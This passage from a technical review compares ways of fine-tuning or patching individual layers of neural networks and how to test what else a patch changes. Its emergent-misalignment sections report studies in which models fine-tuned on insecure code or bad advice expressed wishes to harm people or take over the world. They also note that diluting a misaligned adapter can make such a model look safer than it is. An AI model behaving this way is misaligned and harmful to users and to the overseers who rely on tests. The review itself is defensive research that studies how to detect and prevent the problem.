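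The affected features covered more than the names of the two cities. Some new features responded to Roman mythology and to rival popes, and one that vanished responded to the French Revolution. However, one new feature was among the most affected in 12 of 25 edits, most of them on unrelated subjects. Friedman and Song think it tracks MEMIT's intervention rather than the fact, so a feature that changes during an edit may have nothing to do with the edited fact.

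To test the features' causal effect, they activated or suppressed groups of them in the unedited model, using 24 facts. Activating the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98 points, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their overall influence on the answer. Activating the new features is thus enough to push the model towards the new answer. The two selections were about equally good at suppressing the old answer (42.4 and 41.3 points), and the simpler one did better after a filter for irrelevant changes.

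The suppression test is also weak evidence that the model needs those features. The researchers could set features to as much as minus eight times their normal strength, which disturbs the model far more than removing them would, and they reported the result for each group at its most effective setting. The transcoder was trained on the unedited model and approximates the edited one less well. Its score for how much of the computation it captures fell by about 0.3 on edited facts, so it may miss some of what changed.

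### Resetting one layer to its starting values

Resetting a layer tests more directly whether the model needs that layer's training. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained image classifiers from random weights, then reset one layer at a time to its initial values, leaving the others trained. In the report's notation, this sets α_i = 0 for the reset layer and α_i = 1 for the rest, where θ0 now stands for the random starting weights.

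Resetting some layers, called critical, ruined the network's accuracy, while resetting others, called robust, made little difference. In a simple fully connected network for handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the later ones were much more robust. Larger networks also contained both kinds.

A robust layer can still matter to the network. When the researchers gave a layer fresh random values instead of its own starting values, accuracy usually collapsed, because the other layers had learned to work with those starting values. The reset therefore tests only whether the network needs what the layer learned in training.

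Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a measure. They moved one module, such as a layer, along the line between its starting and trained weights and added random noise of size σ. The module's criticality is the smallest value of

α_i²‖θ1_i − θ0_i‖² / σ²

for which the network's average error on the training data stays below a chosen limit. A module scores low if it works close to its starting weights and tolerates a lot of noise.

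Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 10 in training. One still works at α_i = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of (0.2 × 10/0.1)² = 400. The other needs α_i = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only 0.05, which gives 32,400. The sum of criticality over all modules helped to explain why some network designs generalise better than others, which earlier measures had failed to do.

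Both experiments show that training concentrates some indispensable changes in particular layers. But they show only that these changes are needed when all the other layers keep their trained weights. If the other layers were retrained after the reset, they might make up for the loss. A critical layer is also not necessarily where a particular behaviour resides. For example, resetting a layer that detects edges would ruin the recognition of dogs along with everything else the model recognises.

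### Why one early layer dominates without backpropagation

Yu and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA2-7B show how much the apparent importance of a layer can depend on the training method. Ordinary training computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the loss to each weight. MeZO, the memory-saving method they studied, only runs the model forwards. It nudges all the trainable weights along a random direction z, then along the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient as

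[L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z,

where ε sets the size of the nudge. Each step thus learns a single number about thousands or millions of weights.

These are some of the results of training one layer at a time. WSC tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The layer numbers start at zero:

| Layers trained | WSC, MeZO | WSC, ordinary gradients | DROP, MeZO | DROP, ordinary gradients |
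|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Layer 0 | 37.5 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Layer 1 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 41.1 | 43.9 |
| Layer 8 | 43.3 | 71.2 | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| Layer 20 | 36.5 | 58.7 | 20.3 | 36.1 |
| Layer 31 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| All | 63.5 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 |

Layer 1 stands out only with MeZO. With ordinary gradients, fine-tuning layer 0 or layer 8 worked about as well as fine-tuning layer 1, so their weaker results with MeZO do not mean that they could not be fine-tuned for the tasks.

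Yu and colleagues explain the dominance of layer 1 by its sensitivity and its position. It is the first layer whose output contains extreme values, more than 1,000 times the average size. A small change there strongly affects the loss and passes through all the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, such values first appear at layer 6, which was the best or joint best layer on all three tasks they checked. Sensitivity alone was not enough. A small change at layer 30 of LLaMA2-7B also affected the loss noticeably, but training that layer worked less well.

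Backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each layer, so it can find a useful direction even for a layer that has little effect on the loss. The choice of optimiser may add to the difference. MeZO's step is proportional to the measured change in loss, so a layer barely moves if nudging it barely affects the loss. The paper's settings for ordinary gradients use AdamW, whose adaptive steps let such layers move further. Yu and colleagues tried larger nudges in three other layers without closing the gap, but left MeZO-like methods with adaptive steps to later work.

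A layer that can learn a task by itself doesn't always hold what the model learns when all its layers train together. In one test, researchers trained the whole of LLaMA2-7B with MeZO, then reset every layer except layer 1. On WSC, the resulting model scored 38.5, compared with 63.5 when all the changes were kept and 64.4 when layer 1 was trained alone. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, layer 1's changes kept most of the benefit, with a score of 89.3 compared with 92.3 for the full set of changes.

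### Late layers can learn without harming other abilities

Another way to avoid full backpropagation is better suited to the opposite end of the network. Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, compute the error at the model's output and apply it directly to the MLPs of a few late layers, as if the layers in between passed everything on unchanged. The approximation improves towards the end of the network, where fewer layers lie in between. In six language models, the cosine between the approximate and true gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation) averaged 0.47 to 0.59 over the last quarter of the layers.

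Yu's team and Patil's team therefore recommend different layers partly because their methods get information about the loss in different ways. MeZO needs small weight changes to have large effects, while the output-error method needs layers near the output. Neither preference directly measures where a model stores its knowledge.

Patil's team trained four to seven late layers on mathematical, biomedical or scientific text. They then measured the change in average score on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points:

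| Model | Late layers, output error | Late layers, ordinary gradients | All layers, full fine-tuning | All layers, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.91 | +0.94 | −6.19 | −2.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.14 | – | −0.46 | −0.68 |
| Falcon3-7B | −0.22 | −0.61 | −2.56 | −3.96 |

In the second column, which is the control, training late layers with ordinary gradients also preserved the other abilities, so the protection comes mainly from which layers change, not from the unusual training method.

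The smaller loss on general tests may come partly from learning less. In OLMo-2, perplexity on mathematical text fell by 6.3% with the output-error method, 8.4% with ordinary gradients in the late layers and 11.4% with full fine-tuning. In Qwen3, perplexity on scientific text fell by 6.6% with the output-error method and 37.7% with full fine-tuning. Still, ordinary gradients in the late layers of OLMo-2 gave about three quarters of the improvement from full fine-tuning and caused no loss on the general tests, which is hard to explain by weaker learning alone.

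The size of the damage from full fine-tuning is less certain. Three runs on OLMo-2 lost 1.5, 8.2 and 8.9 points, so one came fairly close to preserving the original scores. Patil and colleagues also report identical perplexities for full fine-tuning at learning rates ten times apart. This is unusual and makes it harder to judge whether gentler training would have done as well.

These results show that training only late layers achieves a useful part of the adaptation. They also support the claim that training late layers is better than training the whole network when other abilities matter. Wang and colleagues found that shrinking the changes in CLIP's early layers removed most of the forgetting, which supports the same claim. The control did not train an equal number of early or middle layers, so it cannot show that late layers are the best choice.

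### A few layers can replace many in low-rank tuning

If layers can stand in for one another, training only some of them should often be enough. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, tested a way to choose which ones. For each layer, they compare the representations that enter it, R_{i−1}, with those that leave it, R_i, and compute

importance_i = 1 − CKA(R_{i−1}, R_i).

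CKA is a measure of similarity that is close to 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs in much the same way. A layer that rearranges them a lot therefore gets a high importance. The researchers trained the half of the layers with the highest values and froze the rest. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Half, chosen by importance | Middle half |
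|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 42.9 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5 | 72.8 | 72.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 75.1 | 74.6 | 76.7 |

The scores for all layers come from an earlier paper, so differences in software or training may explain some of the apparent gain from freezing half the model. Comparing the last two columns is safer because Ogawa and colleagues produced both. The middle half did almost as well as the selected layers in two models and better in the third. But it did much worse in one case, a programming test on which Mistral-7B scored 40.6% with the middle half and 48.2% with the selected layers.

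Fine-tuning one layer was usually not enough. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, the average score over eight language tasks was 78.7 when one selected layer was fine-tuned, 83.7 with three, 84.7 with six and 87.2 with all twelve. Most of the adaptation can be done in a quarter of the layers, but this does not mean that the relevant abilities are stored there. The importance measure shows only how much a layer transforms its input, and a layer can transform its input a lot without being easy to train.

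Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen3-8B. Compared with LoRA in every layer, adapting only five layers made training 55% to 75% faster and lowered performance by 9% to 17%. Their theory supports choosing layers spread through the depth of the model, because weakly coupled layers contribute improvements that overlap less. They also found that early layers often seem to have more error to correct but are harder to optimise, so a good estimate of what a layer could contribute may still fail to identify the best one to train.

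### Why image shifts favour particular layers more than facts do

In surgical fine-tuning, the best part of an image classifier to retrain was different for noise, new kinds of object and swapped labels. None of the experiments compared these shifts with new facts in the same network, so any explanation of why shifts and facts differ is partly conjecture.

One likely reason is that a visual shift disrupts a step that the rest of the network depends on. If noise prevents the early layers from detecting edges, later layers receive poor features for every picture and may be unable to recover some of the lost information. A factual edit, by contrast, starts from a model that still recognises the subject. The subject's vector passes through successive layers, many of which can add the new answer as long as attention can still carry that answer to the end of the prompt.

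The network's design may matter too. Most of the clear preferences came from ResNets, whose blocks work at different resolutions and produce different numbers of features, so one block cannot easily replace another. In a transformer, by contrast, every layer reads from and writes to the same running representation. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on images from a new hospital, the advantage of training the right layer almost disappeared with AdamW.

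The tests also exaggerate the contrast. Researchers test image classifiers on new pictures, but they usually measure a factual edit's reliability on the same prompt used to train it. When Yang and colleagues tested reworded questions, edits to early layers did better. So for both facts and images, layers differ more in how well a correction generalises than in whether they can learn it.

Even when fine-tuning one layer of an image model works much better than fine-tuning the others, this is mainly evidence about the best place to make a correction. It is not enough to locate the fault, because in Lee and colleagues' deliberately damaged ResNet, training an earlier block also repaired damage to the last layer.

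## What else changes in a patched model, and how can it be detected?

A patch that changes few weights can still change many behaviours. A rank-one update, for example, is limited in the kind of change it can make, but it affects every input that has a component along its one input direction, whatever the subject. In a transformer, the edited matrix processes every word of every text, and its output affects all the later layers.

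### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as expressing a wish to hurt people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

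The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues chose those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The damage also varied by question. When they asked the model for its wish, its average alignment score was 66 out of 100, compared with 98 for the model trained on secure code. When the user complained about a husband, the scores were 91 and 94, so a short test could miss the problem if it only included questions like that one.

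Training data other than insecure code can also misalign a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice on health, law, personal finance or car maintenance misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the most upvoted caused some. Engineers therefore cannot rule out misalignment just because the training data look respectable.

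In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a single rank-one adapter in one layer was enough to produce broad misalignment. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. In an MLP down-projection of this model, such an adapter consists of a column of 5,120 numbers and a row of 13,824. Training therefore sets only 18,944 numbers, but the product of the column and row alters a matrix of 71 million weights, about 0.5% of the model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the single-adapter experiment with the financial advice and saw the share of misaligned answers jump soon after training began.

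### Fewer trained weights can mean wider damage

Training fewer weights does not reliably reduce the damage. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank training can adjust only a few directions, so it lowers the loss by shifting the model's general character, while full fine-tuning teaches the model the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

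This ordering depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made roughly a quarter of the answers misaligned. The comparison also covers only one family of models and used a different learning rate for each method. Still, it shows that the number of trained weights cannot be used to measure safety.

Which weights change matters more than how many. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) kept only the largest quarter of the weight changes in a misaligned adapter for Qwen2.5-14B. The model still showed 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of the bad behaviour it had been trained on. When they kept a random quarter instead, both disappeared.

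### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein found that a model often learns the narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for most of them. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven cases, they looked for the last saved copy that was not yet significantly misaligned:

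| Model | Last such step, out of about 40 | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, stopping training early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service provides no intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the alternative there was to lower the learning rate to 3% of its default, which kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

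Early stopping did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task. Many of the test questions concern safety and violence, which are close to medical harm, so it was hard for a model to learn the task without failing the test. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell when they trained models on risky financial advice. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that was clearly better aligned at the same loss.

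"Safe" here means that 720 answers from each model showed no statistically significant difference, so a small difference could still exist. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Stopping early had kept the misalignment out of its ordinary answers but had not removed the tendency.

### Could weight interpolation do the same?

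In CLIP, early stopping and weight interpolation gave much the same trade-off between old and new abilities. Moving a misaligned model part of the way back to its original weights might therefore remove the broad misalignment while keeping most of its task performance. This is a conjecture. Zhou and Rodolà came closest to testing it, but they mixed low-rank adapters and left interpolating all of a model's weights to later work.

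Misaligned adapters were combined with harmless ones of matching size. When the harmless adapter made up 10% of the mixture, a Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice kept 78% of its broad misalignment and about 86% of its bad medical behaviour. At 40%, it kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the medical behaviour. Across four misaligned models, the broad misalignment faded significantly faster than the trained behaviour in 22 of 28 settings, and never significantly slower. A control that scaled the adapter down without adding another gave results in the same direction. This control is the closest to a direct test of weight interpolation, because scaling down an adapter is the same as interpolating with the original model.

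The direction of this result supports the conjecture, but removing nine tenths of the broad misalignment also removed nearly two thirds of what the adapter had learned. The trained behaviour in these experiments was harmful, so it is unclear whether a useful skill would fade at the same rate. The original model also has to be safe. Moving Gemma-3 back towards its pre-trained weights, for example, made it more toxic.

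Mixing can also make a model look safer than it is. Someone who dilutes a suspect adapter and then tests for broad misalignment may find almost none, even though the model still gives much of the bad medical advice.

Patching several tasks in parallel could weaken each correction but leave a side effect common to all the patches almost intact. Zhou and Rodolà mixed two adapters, one trained on medicine and the other on finance, that both caused broad misalignment. The equal mixture kept 95% of the misalignment, compared with 1% when one of the adapters was harmless.

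### Facts that should change together

A factual edit can also change too little. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model should also place the tower in Italy and name the Tiber as the nearest large river. The tower's height and the Louvre's location should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called the implied changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built about 5,000 edits with questions about what each one should and should not change.

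The editing methods tested generally failed to make consistent changes. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. The model can then reason from the new fact as it would from any other sentence, while an edit to the weights mainly makes one answer more likely after one kind of question.

The usual test of generalisation misses this failure because it only rewords the original question. A model could answer every rewording with "Rome" and still say that the tower is in France. The near-perfect reliability of training a single matrix therefore does not show that the model's knowledge is consistent.

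### Supplying the correct answer during the test

Many older editing tests used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one, so a mistake on one token cannot affect later ones. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. Its score with teacher forcing is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

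*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that editing methods with reported success rates of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time in a more realistic test, where the models had to answer ordinary questions in their own words. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed almost completely.

These figures do not apply to every newer method. Yang and colleagues' single-matrix training, for example, stayed reliable when the models wrote freely. However, even without teacher forcing, a test that only compares probabilities can give much better results than free writing does. Heimann and Jacob's model usually gave a new legal value a higher probability than the old one but seldom wrote it.

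### How a good average can hide damage

Choosing a mixing coefficient on a few supported tasks can hide a serious loss on another. In this invented example, the engineer measures accuracy on the patching task and two supported tasks, but not on the last task:

| α | Patching task | Supported task A | Supported task B | Unmeasured task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 88 |
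| 0.8 | 92 | 79 | 78 | 60 |

PAINT's rule averages the patching score with the mean supported score. It gives 65.0, 79.8 and 85.3, so the engineer picks α = 0.8, and the model loses 30 points on the unmeasured task. Adding that task to the supported set changes the averages for α = 0.4 and 0.8 to 81.2 and 82.2, so the rule still selects 0.8. A rule that no task may lose more than three points selects 0.4.

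Choosing the layer with the smallest measured drop on a supported task tends to understate the true drop, because the search favours layers whose measurement errors make the drop look smaller. Suppose that training any of 20 layers lowers the score by 2 points, and that each measurement has an independent random error of about 1 point. The best-looking layer will then appear to lower the score by only about 0.1 points on average. Measuring the chosen layer on a second set of examples, kept out of the search, gives an unbiased estimate.

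Losses can hide inside a single task too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They therefore compare answers question by question and count those that went from right to wrong. With k options per question, a model that guesses will lose some answers by chance, so they subtract the expected number:

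F_true = max(0, F − (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1)),

where F is the share of answers lost and a_before and a_after are the accuracies. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after a patch, but loses 80 answers and gains 80 others. Average accuracy shows no change. Chance explains 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 3% of the questions, or 30 lost answers, which leaves 50 that the patch probably cost.

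The correction assumes that, on each question, a model either always gives the right answer or picks among the options with equal probability. Randomness in generation can also change some answers, so it helps to run the original model twice and count how many change without a patch.

### A test procedure

No single score covers all these failures. A reasonable procedure for a patched model, with a few of the steps applying only to language models, is:

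1. Set aside two groups of tasks before training. Use one to choose α, the layer and the stopping point, and open the other only at the end.
2. Test the correction on new examples and on paraphrases. Let a language model write its answers in full, and ask about facts that should change as a consequence.
3. Test closely related cases that should stay the same, then unrelated abilities. Report the loss on every task and the number of answers lost, as well as the average.
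4. Send harmful requests, and also ask ordinary open questions about the model's wishes, other people and everyday problems.
5. Compare the patched model with the original and, where possible, with a copy trained in the same way on harmless data.
6. Train the patched model a little further on another task, then repeat the tests.

Both kinds of safety question in step 4 are necessary because emergent misalignment mostly appears as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a high refusal rate does not rule it out. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the misaligned GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure copy. Rao and colleagues also saw little sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests.

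Truthfulness also needs its own test. Schreiber and Goldstein measured it separately from general alignment, and only 5 of the 15 affected cases got worse on both.

When choosing the questions, it helps to start near the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 chat prompts were from the prompts used in harmful fine-tuning, using the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the study averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Distance is still a practical way to find the questions most at risk.

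The amount of misalignment a test finds also depends on the format of its questions. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A test should therefore include some questions in the same format as the training data.

Detecting rare behaviour requires checking many answers. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of its answers, a test with 400 answers has a 13% chance of finding no cases. As a rule of thumb, finding no cases in n answers makes rates above 3/n unlikely, so a model that gives 400 clean answers could still misbehave at a rate of up to about 0.75%.

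The procedure includes a repeat after further training because a patch may not last. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Only 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were matched, the model became misaligned again. The apparently lasting repair had depended on a superficial difference in the data, so the comparison copy in step 5 should train on answers of similar length and style.

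### Can internal signals replace behavioural tests?

Several research groups have found directions in a model's representation that seem to control misalignment. A single direction shared by all misaligned models would make detection easier, but the ones found so far are less general than they first appeared. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

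Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model away from such a direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers unexpectedly rose from about 24% to about 50%. Rao and colleagues found that abrupt turns in an adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Internal measurements can help researchers decide where to look, but they cannot yet replace asking the model questions.

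### Replay: preventing the damage during training

Another approach is to prevent forgetting while the model trains. Replay mixes material from earlier training with the new examples. The original data are often private or too large, but a language model can write a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues sampled text from the original model and penalised the fine-tuned model for predicting that text differently:

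L = L_new + λ Σ_v p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v)),

where p₀ and p are the original and current probabilities of each possible next token v, averaged over the sampled text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives two words 70% and 30%, the penalty is zero while those probabilities stay the same, and 0.08 if both move to 50%.

They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To produce the replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote scientific abstracts, stories and code. Standard fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on three tests of general knowledge. The penalty removed nearly all of this loss, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Ordinary next-word training on the other model's data made forgetting worse, probably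 because the model had to learn another kind of text.

Replay worked better than restricting how the weights could change. In a model with 205 million weights, low-rank adapters learned less mathematics than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Replay also allowed a high learning rate, which shortens training.

Replay cannot help much when a model has no room left for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. With replay, the first copy could learn Spanish without losing English, but the second lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Most of these experiments used very small models, and the largest had about a billion weights, so it is uncertain how much replay would help a much larger model.

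Mixing in ordinary data also reduces emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets and added 5% of harmless instructions and answers. They chose examples that misaligned models found much harder to predict than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. These are the shares of misaligned answers to general questions, in per cent:

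| Training data | No defence | 5% selected data | Penalty for changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The selected data cut misalignment by 94% on average, and the models still learned the narrow task. But 11% to 15% of their general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% before training, and each figure comes from a single run.

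The penalty in the last column resembles Marek and colleagues' but can severely limit learning. On an artificial task in which arithmetic symbols exchanged meanings, models trained with it learned almost nothing, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%. This is probably because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the new examples, which holds the model to its old answers on the material it is supposed to learn. Marek and colleagues applied theirs to separate text. Replay text that contains the fault would still tend to preserve it, so an engineer should check the samples before using them.

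### When is it better to patch afterwards?

If an engineer controls the training run and the model can generate text, replay is a sensible first choice. Patching afterwards is better when someone else has already fine-tuned the model and has not released the data, because interpolation needs only the original and fine-tuned weights and some test questions. Interpolation also works for models like CLIP, which cannot generate pictures to replay, and it lets the engineer choose the balance between old and new abilities after training.

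Interpolation is less promising after long or intensive training. Harmon and colleagues mixed three post-trained language models with the models they came from. Even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost some answers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart. The main comparisons in the replay experiments did not include interpolation, so it is unclear how the two methods compare after a short fine-tune, where interpolation has worked best. An engineer could also train with replay and then test a few mixtures of the old and new weights.

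Correcting only a model's outputs is a weaker option. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) tried to undo forgetting in 14 pairs of language models by rescaling the later model's scores and adding a fixed bonus or penalty for each common token. This recovered at most 36% of the lost ability to predict web text, and about 1% in models that had trained further on mathematics. Yang could not determine how much a better-fitted adjustment would recover.
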